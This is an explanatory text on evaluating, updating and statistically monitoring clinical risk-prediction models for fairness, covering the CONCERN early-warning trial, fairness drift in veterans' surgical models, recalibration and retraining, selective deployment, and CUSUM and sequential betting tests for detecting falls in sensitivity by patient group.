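### CONCERN: a randomized trial

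CONCERN is an early-warning system based on how nurses document their work. A worried nurse may check vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy is every six, or withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow. The model turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. This could be inequitable if nurses watch some patients less closely than others who are just as sick, because those patients may get lower risk scores.

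In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in the northeastern United States to show the icon or continue usual care. The units were ordinary wards and intensive-care units at four hospitals in two health systems. The trial ran for a year in each system and covered 60,893 hospital stays in total.

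Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the icon and 265 of 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death at any moment, was 0.644 (95% interval 0.532 to 0.778). NEJM Journal Watch estimates one death avoided for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common with the icon, which Rossetti and colleagues take as a sign that staff acted earlier.

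The counts of 181 and 265 do not include every death, because the analysis followed each patient only until the first of five events: death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or discharge. With the icon, the published counts for these events (181, 123, 1,461, 505 and 30,754) add up to 33,024. A patient who died after moving to intensive care therefore counts as a transfer. Since the icon increased transfers, it may have shifted some deaths out of the count. After adjustment, the extra transfers and the avoided deaths both come to roughly 3.4 per 1,000 stays. This shift could explain part of the fall in deaths, but it could explain the whole fall only if nearly every extra transferred patient died, which is implausible.

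The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. Staff could write such an order after seeing a red icon, so the tool may have influenced who was counted, as the emails to palliative care may have in Toronto.

### Who benefited from CONCERN

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, used the trial's data to test whether staff used the tool equally across patient groups and whether it worked equally well for them. They measured use by how often clinicians opened the screen that explains a score, which did not differ significantly by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. This is only weak evidence that staff responded equally, because a doctor who sees a red icon can go straight to the bedside without opening that screen, and another can open it and do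 nothing.

The effect on deaths was similar in most groups but appears to have been larger among patients whose primary language was not English, who usually have more trouble being heard. These patients accounted for about 19% of stays, and their hazard ratio was 0.419 (0.287 to 0.610). The published figures imply a ratio of roughly 0.75 for English speakers, so both groups benefited.

One possible reason is that patients who can't easily tell a doctor they feel worse depend more on other signals, and CONCERN passes on the nurse's worry without the patient having to explain anything. Moore, Raff and colleagues, in *Reducing Rapid Response System Inequities for Non English Speaking Hospitalized Patients*, suggest something similar about a project at the University of North Carolina, where objective criteria and reliable interpreters may have reduced delays caused by communication problems.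 Neither study tested this explanation for CONCERN.

The difference between the language groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0082) and would remain so after a strict correction for four comparisons, but it may still be due to chance. The reporting checklist for the published trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), has "N/A" under methods for subgroup analyses, which suggests that nobody had planned the language comparison as part of the trial.

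Missing language records can also make one language group look sicker than it is, depending on how a trial classifies the patients who lack them. In *Preferred Language and Inpatient Mortality*, researchers looked up patients whose language was missing from hospital records and found that it was often missing because of how ill they were on arrival. Of those whose language they could establish, 28% did not prefer English, compared with 17% in the original records.

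For other groups, finding a similar effect mostly means that the trial could not detect a difference. At the trial's average death rates, about 27 Black patients would have died with the icon and 40 without it. Even if the icon helped Black patients as much as everyone else, the interval around their hazard ratio would run from about 0.40 to 1.05. About four Asian patients would have died with the icon and six without it. Records for about a quarter of stays listed the patient's race as "other" or omitted it.

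### Accurate predictions that make one group wait

In appointment scheduling, accurate predictions can still lead to harm because of how a clinic uses them. Doctors lose time when patients don't turn up, so some clinics predict who is likely to miss an appointment and double-book those slots. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this practice using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. Standard scheduling methods minimize a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime, so they put the patients most likely to miss an appointment in or right after overbooked slots, where waits tend to be longest.

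Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients in group A keep 90% of their appointments and patients in group B keep 70%. Two patients booked into the same 30-minute slot will both turn up 81% of the time if they are from A and 49% of the time if they are from B, so the clinic will have fewer overlapping patients if it double-books B. Patients in B who come will then wait 10.5 minutes on average, while patients in A who have a slot to themselves won't wait. A more accurate model would not change this unless it could tell which patients in B were going to come.

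In simulations using a real clinic's attendance records, Samorani and colleagues found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. They did not measure actual waits. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, stated more broadly that Black patients can wait 30% longer at doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities. The study does not support a figure for clinics in general.

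The proposed remedy keeps the same predictions but changes the scheduling goal. The schedule minimizes the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, rather than everyone's waiting time, an idea close to worst-group training. In the researchers' tests, this removed the racial gap at a similar overall cost, which methods that ignored race could not do. These results are also simulated, so it is unknown whether patients would notice shorter waits in a working clinic.

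### What each design can attribute to the model

A before-and-after study cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In Toronto, those other changes included the pandemic, the near-disappearance of influenza admissions and new training for doctors and nurses. Comparison wards help if outcomes in both groups of wards would have changed in the same way without the model. The same design can be used across institutions. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, lists a study that followed 94 nursing homes with an AI feature in their electronic records and 124 with the same records but without it. Homes that choose to buy the feature may differ from the rest in other ways, such as money or management.

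Random assignment deals with this better because chance decides which wards get the tool, and a pandemic or staff shortage affects both groups. The CONCERN trial randomized 74 wards, which balances the groups less reliably than randomizing its 60,893 patients individually would have. Of the 37 usual-care wards, 12 were intensive-care units, compared with 9 of the 37 wards with the tool, and usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness. The researchers adjusted for both differences. Patients also moved between the two groups of wards, so the researchers assigned each event to the ward where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

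Neither design isolates the effect of the prediction model. CHARTwatch came with phone alerts, a care pathway and emails that help charge nurses assign experienced colleagues to the sickest patients. CONCERN came with training sessions, pocket cards and posters. Staff who know researchers are studying their ward may also be more attentive, whatever the scores are. To find out how much the predictions contribute, researchers would have to give comparison wards the same alerts and training, but based on a simpler score.

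If a group makes up 15% of patients, detecting a difference in effect between that group and everyone else takes about eight times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. CONCERN had many more patients than it needed to detect a one-third fall in deaths, but it would probably have missed a difference that large between Black patients and the rest. Most evaluations are much smaller, and for rarer outcomes, such as the suicides that REACH VET is meant to prevent, no single hospital system could run an evaluation large enough to compare groups.

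Researchers therefore often compare groups on more frequent events, such as vital-sign checks, prescriptions or code status orders. A hospital can detect a gap in these within months. But more checks help only if they lead to better treatment, and even a tenfold change can be hard to classify as a benefit or a harm, as with the Toronto orders.

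## Following models for years: gaps that open, and what updates do to them

An evaluation that runs for a year or two can miss slow changes. Surgeons adopt new techniques, hospitals change how they record diagnoses and the mix of patients shifts, while the model still relies on patterns from old records. Change can also be abrupt, as it was early in the coronavirus pandemic, when one sepsis model issued 43% more alerts and was temporarily taken out of use. Such changes may hurt predictions for one group more than for another. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) call the result fairness drift, a change over time in the gap between a model's performance for two groups.

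### Ten years of operations on veterans

Davis and colleagues studied 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They based the models on a public calculator from the American College of Surgeons, which doctors use to discuss the risks of an operation with patients. Each model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs included illnesses, vital signs and the type of operation, but not race or ethnicity. The team then ran the models on all the later operations, once unchanged and once with automatic updates, and measured performance every quarter by race and by sex.

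At the start, performance differed more by sex than by race. The table shows women's results minus men's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for sensitivity.

| Outcome | Accuracy | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | +12.5 | +12.5 | +8.6 (−22.5 to +21.5) |
| Readmission | +9.6 | +11.4 | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) |
| Pneumonia | +9.0 | +9.3 | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |

The models were more accurate for women but missed a larger share of their readmissions and pneumonias. Overall sensitivity for pneumonia was 72%, which implies about 55% for women. If 10 of 1,000 women develop pneumonia, a sensitivity 17.9 points lower means about two more missed cases, while a specificity 9.3 points higher means 92 fewer false alarms. That is 90 more women classified correctly, which makes accuracy 9 points higher.

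Women had complications less often than men, so even a perfect model with one threshold for everyone might well show this pattern. AUC and calibration did not differ clearly by sex, but the test data included only about 2,600 operations on women, too few to rule out real differences.

### One correction for everyone

The updating system used a moving calibration curve to convert the model's score into a risk estimate based on recent outcomes. For example, it might convert a score of 10% to a risk of 8%. After each new outcome, the system adjusted the curve slightly towards it, so recent patients counted most.

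A drift detector called Adwin tracked the distance between the scores and the curve, which is two percentage points in this example. When recent distances exceeded older ones by more than chance would explain, it raised an alarm and kept only the recent records. A statistical test on those records then selected the mildest sufficient correction. The options were to leave the model alone, shift all the scores up or down, shift and also stretch or compress them, or bend them along a flexible curve. Over the decade, the system corrected the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

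All these corrections apply one rule to everybody, so a Black patient and a White patient with the same score get the same new score. The detector also pools all patients. If women have 9% of the operations and their scores drift by two points while men's do not change, the average distance grows by only 0.18 points. A detector for women alone would register the full two points, though from far fewer patients.

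### Gaps that widen on one measure and narrow on another

Accuracy and calibration worsened over the years in all three unchanged models. In the readmission model, performance declined by similar amounts for Black and White patients, so the gap between them stayed about the same. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for Black patients. It had started 1.3 points higher for them, so the gap probably reversed. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

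The pneumonia model was more accurate for women than for men, and that gap grew over time. The gap in calibration between the sexes narrowed, because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. If men's scores drifted too high, that would explain both changes, since false alarms would lower men's accuracy and their predicted risks would move away from the observed ones.

The narrower gap did not benefit women. Updating the model then improved calibration mostly for men, who had ten times as many operations as women, and left a wider gap between the sexes than the unchanged model had in later years. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have concluded that the update made the model worse, although calibration did not worsen for either men or women.

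Updating the models brought the accuracy gap between women and men almost back to its starting size for readmission and partway back for death, and had no detectable effect for pneumonia. The readmission updates restored accuracy and calibration but reduced overall sensitivity to below its starting level, in a model that had already missed more of women's readmissions than men's.

Davis and colleagues calculated the scores from old records, and no surgeon saw them. In live use, successful precautions would make correct warnings look like false alarms. If staff took precautions more often for one group, the measured gap would change even if the model did not. The researchers also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a strict cut-off (p < 0.01).

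Even a national health system can have too few patients in some groups for researchers to compare them each quarter. Native American and Alaska Native veterans had 11,396 operations from 2014 to 2023, or about 290 a quarter, of which perhaps three ended in death. The comparison by race therefore covered only Black and White patients.

### A score that always flags one veteran in ten

The same agency was using its Care Assessment Need score for part of the period that researchers have studied. The score estimates the chance that a veteran will die or enter hospital within 90 days. The agency recalculates it weekly for more than five million people and converts it to a percentile from 0 to 99. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, the oncologist Ravi Parikh says staff use it to manage individual patients' care and to decide where to put services.

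In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues, including Parikh (2025), recalculated the score for each December from 2016 to 2020. They used a version trained on 2016 data, which the agency introduced in January 2019. Among veterans at or above the 90th percentile, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The team estimates that the higher false alarm rate produced 18,288 extra false alarms in the final year.

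Most of this drop happened because fewer veterans died or entered hospital, not because the score became worse at finding people at risk. The threshold is a percentile, so the score flags a tenth of veterans however many of them fall ill. The share who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mainly in the first year of the pandemic. In 2016 the score flagged 48% of the veterans who had the outcome. If it had flagged the same proportion in 2020, precision would still have fallen to about 14.4%. The lower outcome rate may be why the drift did not shrink when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most. The one fault they found in the model itself was poor calibration among the veterans with the highest scores.

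The drop still had consequences. The share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, which the agency tracks, barely moved between 2018 and 2020 (2.9% to 2.8%). But among those who had a visit, the share who neither died nor entered hospital in the following 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Parikh warns that managers can take reassurance from such a figure while the group of patients behind it changes.

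Kolla and colleagues' main analysis pooled all veterans, so it doesn't show whether the score drifted more for women or for Black veterans, two groups whose shares of the population grew in these years. The score uses office visits and laboratory tests, and the pandemic disrupted both. If visits and tests fell more for some groups than for others, those groups' scores would have shifted more.

An update that applies the same increasing function to everyone's score would not help here, because the ranking would stay the same and the model would flag the same tenth of people.

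### Retraining again and again

Retraining goes further than recalibration because the model learns new weights for its inputs. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four policies using glucose records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three long spells of very high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, retrained the model as each batch arrived, and tested it on the next batch and on a fixed set of held-out patients. The table gives the average AUC and the average gap in sensitivity between groups, in percentage points.

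| Training data for each update | AUC | Gap by sex | By age | By caregiver's education | By household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never updated) | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The gap was larger for all four groupings when the model was never updated than when it was retrained on all the data. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently widened disparities. Their figures support this for age, education and income when compared with the two policies that used older data, but for sex, retraining on the latest batch gave the smallest gap. The random sample did nearly as well as the full data, although it was only about as large as one batch. The latest batch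 therefore probably did worse because it covered a narrow range of patients rather than because it was small.

These gaps are imprecise because a batch contained about 20 patients on average. They are also absolute differences, so they average more than zero even when the model works equally well for both groups.

Retraining can also change the prediction for a patient whose data have stayed the same, and the AUC would not reveal this. Up to 7% of predictions flipped between one model and the next. More than a fifth of predictions flipped for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of children from higher-income households. Predictions were also less stable for girls, older children and children of less educated caregivers. The differences are small, but a family that gets a warning from one version and none from the next has reason to stop trusting both.

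Retraining does not reliably remove a gap either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) tested a model of prolonged opioid use on veterans' records. Retraining raised the overall AUC, but the model still performed worse for patients with severe illnesses or earlier exposure to opioids.

### Correcting the scores within each group

If a shared correction can't close a gap between groups, an operator can correct each group's scores separately. Whether that is necessary depends on how the scores are wrong. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) reports that one correction for all patients improved calibration both overall and across subgroups for a model in use at a New York health system. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) reports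 that a shared correction improved overall calibration but magnified the differences between groups. That will happen if, for example, scores are too high for a large group and already about right for a small one.

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested group-by-group correction on two widely used formulas, one for heart disease and stroke and one for bone fractures, each in more than a million patients. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both formulas were well calibrated overall but poorly in many groups.

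They adapted one of a family of methods. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) describes the steps these methods follow. If women with scores between 10% and 20% have an average score of 15%, but only 11% of them have the outcome, the program lowers each of their scores by four percentage points. It corrects every other group and band of scores in the same way. An immigrant woman may get two corrections, and one can make the other inaccurate, so the program repeats the process until the error in every group and band is below a set limit. In the study of emergency admissions, the limit was one percentage point.

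After the correction, the variance between groups in the ratio of observed to predicted risk fell by 98.8% for the heart formula and 94.3% for the fracture formula. The improvement may also outlast some changes in the population. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, applied a similar correction and then tested it on patients from another time and place and, in a second experiment, on a population altered by migration. The average calibration error was 71.8% lower than without the correction. Neither study followed a corrected model quarter by quarter, so it is unclear how often an operator would have to repeat the correction.

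This method helps small groups least, because below some minimum group size a correction mostly fits chance variation. Barda and colleagues required at least 5,000 people in a group, according to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026).

Correcting a model also relies on the recorded outcomes. *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticises researchers who adjust a model for a population without asking why its scores were wrong. Its main example is the Framingham heart-disease model, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In both cases, researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and disease rate with those of the new population but did not discuss the cause of the error. If the cause is undertesting, recalibration can do harm,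 as in the earlier example of missed infections.

### A model for each group

Recalibration barely changes how a model ranks patients within a group. A separate model trained on that group might rank them better if there are enough records. But Afrose, Song and colleagues found that models trained on one group alone did worse than the shared model on almost every measure (*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, 2022).

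One method keeps every patient's records and adds copies of the rarest ones. To build a model for Black patients in intensive care, researchers duplicated the records of Black patients who died, up to 19 times, trained a model on each version of the data and picked the best. A single model for all patients had caught 50% of deaths among Black patients, compared with 61% overall. In a task that predicted death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis, sensitivity (the share of deaths the model caught) rose from 62% to 78% for Asian patients when they had their own model. The models built for Black and Hispanic patients reached 55% and 58% for Asian patients. Across four tasks, the model built for a group had the highest sensitivity for that group in 16 of 24 comparisons.

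Part of the gain probably comes with more false alarms. Copying the records of patients who died makes death look more common in the group than it is. This raises the group's risk scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. For patients under 30, the average of sensitivity and specificity fell in one of the comparisons because the model wrongly flagged more survivors. The copies add no new patients, so the method shares the limits of reweighting. Afrose and colleagues say the method doesn't address underdiagnosis or poor measurement.

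Separate models for each group take more work to maintain over several years. Each model can drift, and an operator can detect this only with enough recent outcomes from that model's group. The operator must also decide which model to use for a Black patient over 90, who belongs to two of the groups. *From bedside to bench* (2026) advises deciding case by case whether to use separate models, because their smaller samples could worsen inequalities.

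### Withholding the model from people it serves badly

An operator who can't fix a model for a group may switch it off for that group alone. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend this as better than either delaying the model for everyone or releasing it for everyone and accepting harm to some.

Their easier case is a breast cancer model that University of Cambridge researchers built from the records of almost a million women. About one breast cancer patient in a hundred is a man, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that the model might recommend the wrong treatment for men. Using the model only for women leaves men's care no worse than before, while waiting for enough data on men would deny its benefits to a much larger number of women.

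Melanoma is a harder case, because people with dark skin already get worse care and past injustice partly explains the missing data. Google trained the model behind its DermAssist skin app on 16,530 samples, of which 46 showed the darkest skin type. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that if such an app did people with dark skin more harm than good, its maker should offer it only to people with light skin while urgently collecting more data. They think that if the app helped people with dark skin on balance, despite extra false alarms, it should be offered to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group.

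Whether to withhold a model from a group therefore depends on how that group would fare without it, which can't be determined from the gap between groups. In the earlier ward example, the model raised the number of patients caught from 50 to 80 in group A and from 50 to 60 in group B. If the model were withheld from B because it works less well there, ten fewer patients in B would be caught and the gap would widen from 20 to 30. Withholding it would make sense only if B did worse with the model than with nurses alone, for instance because staff trusted low scores and stopped checking.

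One objection to selective deployment is that it leaves people who are already worse off without the benefit. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that the worse off deserve priority but not absolute priority, and that denying a large benefit to others would not help the worse off. They say any exclusion should come with better access to doctors, open disclosure and a regulated plan to end it. They also concede that selective deployment may tempt companies to build for the majority and make vague promises about the rest, and that some small groups may never be included. Their argument covers rare conditions, and they say common ones such as diabetes, where developers could collect the data, raise different questions.

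Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics* that it is premature to treat good test results for the favoured group as a sign of benefit, so a hospital might accept an inequity in return for very little benefit.

Models can exclude marginalized patients without using group labels. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, discuss models that decline to score patients who are unlike the training data and refer them to a clinician. They warn that this could repeatedly exclude the same marginalized people, and that the check may fail for the patients it should protect. When Bilionis and colleagues tried such a rule, it declined to score more than a tenth of the weeks for 8.4% of children from lower-income households and 5.3% of those from higher-income ones. A referral may make up for the lost warning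 if a specialist sees the child promptly, but not if the child is put on a waiting list.

Gallifant and colleagues recommend silent evaluation, in which a model runs in the background without affecting care. A hospital could keep doing this for an excluded group and compare the scores with known outcomes to help decide whether the exclusion should end. It would also have to keep checking the included groups. The veterans' pneumonia model was slightly more accurate for Black patients than for White patients in 2013, but its accuracy then declined faster for Black patients, which a decision based on that year's test would have missed.

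## Statistical monitoring of a deployed model for each group

To catch a decline like that, a hospital has to compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes, separately for each group, for as long as the model is in use. A program can run this comparison every night. The main obstacle is that the groups a model is most likely to fail often have so few cases that a failure takes months to detect.

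### Planning a monitor

Suppose a hospital uses a ward alert, and 80 of its patients deteriorate in a typical month, four of whom speak little English. Staff first name the harm they fear, for example that patients in this group will deteriorate without an alert. They then choose a measure that reflects that harm, in this case sensitivity.

Other uses need other measures, and *KAISEN*, the auditing tool mentioned earlier, comes with an analysis of three such uses. If a model predicts readmission, the share of missed cases matters most, because a missed patient loses home visits and early appointments, while a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. Missed cases also matter most in sepsis, but the comparison should hold the alarm rate fixed, because a model can always miss fewer patients by flagging more. If a model predicts death in hospital, false alarms can do serious harm too, because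 a wrongly high score may prompt a premature talk with the family about the aims of treatment.

A monitor should not rely on the AUC alone, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven kidney injury models whose predicted risks drifted away from the observed risks over nine years, although the models still ranked patients about as well as before.

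The hospital then sets a baseline and decides how large a fall it will tolerate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two options. A monitor can raise an alarm when the model's performance has dropped from its past level by more than a set margin, such as 10 percentage points, or whenever performance is below a fixed minimum. The choice matters for a group that the model served badly from the start. If sensitivity for that group was 60% at launch and stays there, a comparison with past performance will never raise an alarm.

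Good monitoring also tracks what staff do, since equally accurate scores can still lead to unequal care. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes sepsis care as a series of steps: the model flags a patient, a physician assistant with limited time checks on the patient, and treatment starts within the eight-hour shift or later. A hospital can compare groups at each step. Data on staff actions also accumulate faster, because every flagged patient counts, not only those who deteriorate. If the model flags 80% of the small group's four monthly cases, and 40% of its alerts are correct, it flags about eight patients a month in that group.

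### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm helps only if someone reads it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues propose in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) that hospitals set up standing units for this work, in which clinicians, administrators, IT staff and statisticians work with the model's developers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls for senior clinicians and safety teams to review the figures weekly or monthly, and again after an incident, a sudden shift or a software update. Its list of things to watch includes clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the model.

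People who monitor a model have to find the cause of a shift in its performance before they change anything. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, give an example from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which uses a model to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, the model flagged about 19 patients for each one who had the outcome. That number jumped in February 2021, and the monthly median from then on was 136, because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader set of patients. Among the kind of patients it had scored before, the number was 22, so the model's performance for them had hardly changed.

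The hospital should also know in advance how it can respond to an alarm. The licence for a purchased model may forbid the hospital to adjust it, in which case the hospital can only pause the model or complain to the vendor. If the hospital can adjust the model, the adjustment has to correct the measure that set off the alarm. In *KAISEN*'s simulated data, giving each group its own threshold narrowed the gap in error rates between groups in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the model separately for each group made the predicted risks more accurate but narrowed that gap in only 19 of the 48 runs.

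### How long a fall takes to show

Suppose sensitivity in a group has been 80% and drops to 60%. The number of cases a test needs to detect this depends on the old sensitivity p₀, the new one p₁, and how often the hospital will accept a mistake. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, it is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

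With 0.8 and 0.6, this comes to about 29 patients, counting only those who have the outcome. The table applies this to the two groups in the hypothetical hospital.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cases needed | Group with 4 cases a month | Group with 76 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 13 | 3 months | 5 days |
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 7 months | 12 days |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 27 months | 6 weeks |

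In either group, a fall to 60% means about six extra missed patients among those 29 cases. The hospital can fix the problem within two weeks in the larger group, but in the smaller group staff work with the faulty model for more than half a year, and one time in five the test will still not have detected the fall.

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the old sensitivity were known. If the hospital has to estimate it from the group's own cases, it needs about 64 cases from before sensitivity fell and 64 from after. For the smaller group, collecting them takes 16 months before the fall and 16 months after.

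*P-WIN deployment* reports on a model that warns staff of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. Sensitivity was 83% for White patients and 57% for Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the paper describes the model as fair across demographic groups. But the confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, which suggests about 16 events. With so few events, a gap of 26 points can easily fail to reach significance, so the result is a reason to keep monitoring. The analysis excluded groups with fewer than ten events.

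A hospital can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms, looking only for large falls, or pooling its data with other hospitals. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor together through the networks they already use to exchange records. Ten similar hospitals would together see 40 cases a month from the smaller group and could detect a fall to 60% in about three weeks. That works only if the model is failing in all of them, because data from the other nine would mask a fault at one hospital.

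### A running count of misses

The calculation above assumes that someone picks a start date and runs one test. Hospitals don't know in advance when a model will start to fail, so they need a method that can detect a change at any time. The best-known such method is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have long used to spot faulty machines. It distinguishes a sustained change from ordinary variation.

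A simple version for sensitivity gives 2 points for each missed case and takes away 1 for each case the model flagged. The total never goes below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ), where xₜ is 2 for a miss and −1 for a flagged case

The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, say 8. Suppose the total starts at zero, rises by 2 for each deteriorating patient the model misses, and falls by 1 for each one it flags. If the next seven patients to deteriorate are missed, missed, flagged, missed, missed, flagged and missed, the total goes 2, 4, 3, 5, 7, 6, 8, and the alarm goes off at the seventh patient. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a long run of flagged patients could hide a later run of missed ones.

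At a sensitivity of 80%, the total drifts down and the chart raises a false alarm about once every 254 cases. At 60%, the total drifts up and reaches the limit of 8 after 23 cases on average. The group with four cases a month would therefore have about one false alarm every five years, and the chart would take about six months to detect the fall in sensitivity. The group with 76 cases a month would have a false alarm about every three months at this limit. Raising the limit to 10 lengthens that interval to nearly nine months, and detection then takes 32 cases, or 13 days.

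Such limits may not carry over from one hospital to another. *KAISEN* ran a CUSUM chart on the gap in error rates between groups in simulated data. Whether the chart failed depended much more on the set of simulated patients than on the disease. Seven of the eight missed changes occurred in sets of patients that produced none of the 27 false alarms. A limit that causes false alarms in one population can therefore miss real changes in another, at least in simulations.

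### A test that allows constant checking

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if a hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs a separate test on each month's data, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model's performance never changes. A newer family of tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however often the hospital checks the results.

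Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, explain these tests as a game of betting against the model. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each case:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜZₜ)

Zₜ is a number between −1 and 1 that averages zero when the model works as intended. λₜ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must choose before seeing the case. To test for a sensitivity of 80%, the auditor sets Zₜ to 0.8 for a missed case and −0.2 for a flagged one. With a bet of 1.25, a missed case doubles the wealth and a flagged case multiplies it by 0.75. If sensitivity is 80%, the wealth stays at 1 on average (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1), and no betting strategy can make it grow on average.

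By Ville's inequality, if the expected wealth does not grow, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life, even if they check after every patient. If sensitivity is 60%, the wealth in this example reaches 20 after about 30 cases, slightly more than the single test needed.

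That speed depends on choosing the bet well. Bharti and colleagues keep the bet between −0.5 and 0.5 and use a program that sets it from past cases. With a bet of 0.5, the same alarm would take about 45 cases. In their theory, the time to an alarm grows roughly with the inverse square of the shortfall, so detecting a shortfall half as large takes about four times as long.

This test is slow to detect failure in a model that previously worked well. After 100 cases at 80% sensitivity, the wealth in the example would typically have shrunk to about 0.0001, and recovering that loss would take nearly 90 extra cases. The CUSUM avoids this by not letting its score fall below zero, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) combines betting with methods for finding the moment of change. The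 general idea is to start new bets at later dates and add up their weighted results, so that losses from earlier good years don't mask recent failures.

### False alarms from many groups

The more groups a hospital monitors, the more false alarms it should expect. If it runs the simple chart with a limit of 8 on 20 groups, each with four cases a month, it will get a false alarm about every three months.

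The standard correction for betting tests raises the alarm threshold from 1/α to k/α when there are k groups. With 20 groups and α = 0.05, each group's test must reach a wealth of 400 instead of 20, which roughly doubles the time to detect a failure. For a group with four cases a month, that time rises from seven months to more than a year. Adding groups "just in case" therefore delays detection, and the delay is longest for small groups.

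Bharti and colleagues study two ways of combining the evidence instead. An auditor can average the wealth across groups, or multiply it, and raise an alarm when the result reaches 20. If the model has become slightly worse for everyone and the wealth is 1.2 in each of 20 groups, the average is 1.2, but the product is about 38, which triggers an alarm. If the wealth is 400 in one group and 0.7 in the other 19, the average is about 21, which triggers an alarm, while the product is below 1. Averaging is therefore safer when the concern is that the model performs badly for one group, and it never raises the alarm later than the standard correction does. Bharti and colleagues also construct a test that balances the two methods.

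An alarm from a combined test means only that something is wrong in at least one group, so staff must find out which. The test is also designed for a setting with one new observation from every group at each step, which doesn't neatly match a hospital that sees 76 cases from one group for every four from another.

### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

Some outcomes, such as death within 90 days, take months to appear. Others appear in the records only after an expert has read an image. In the meantime, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs and scores, which it has for every patient on the day the model runs.

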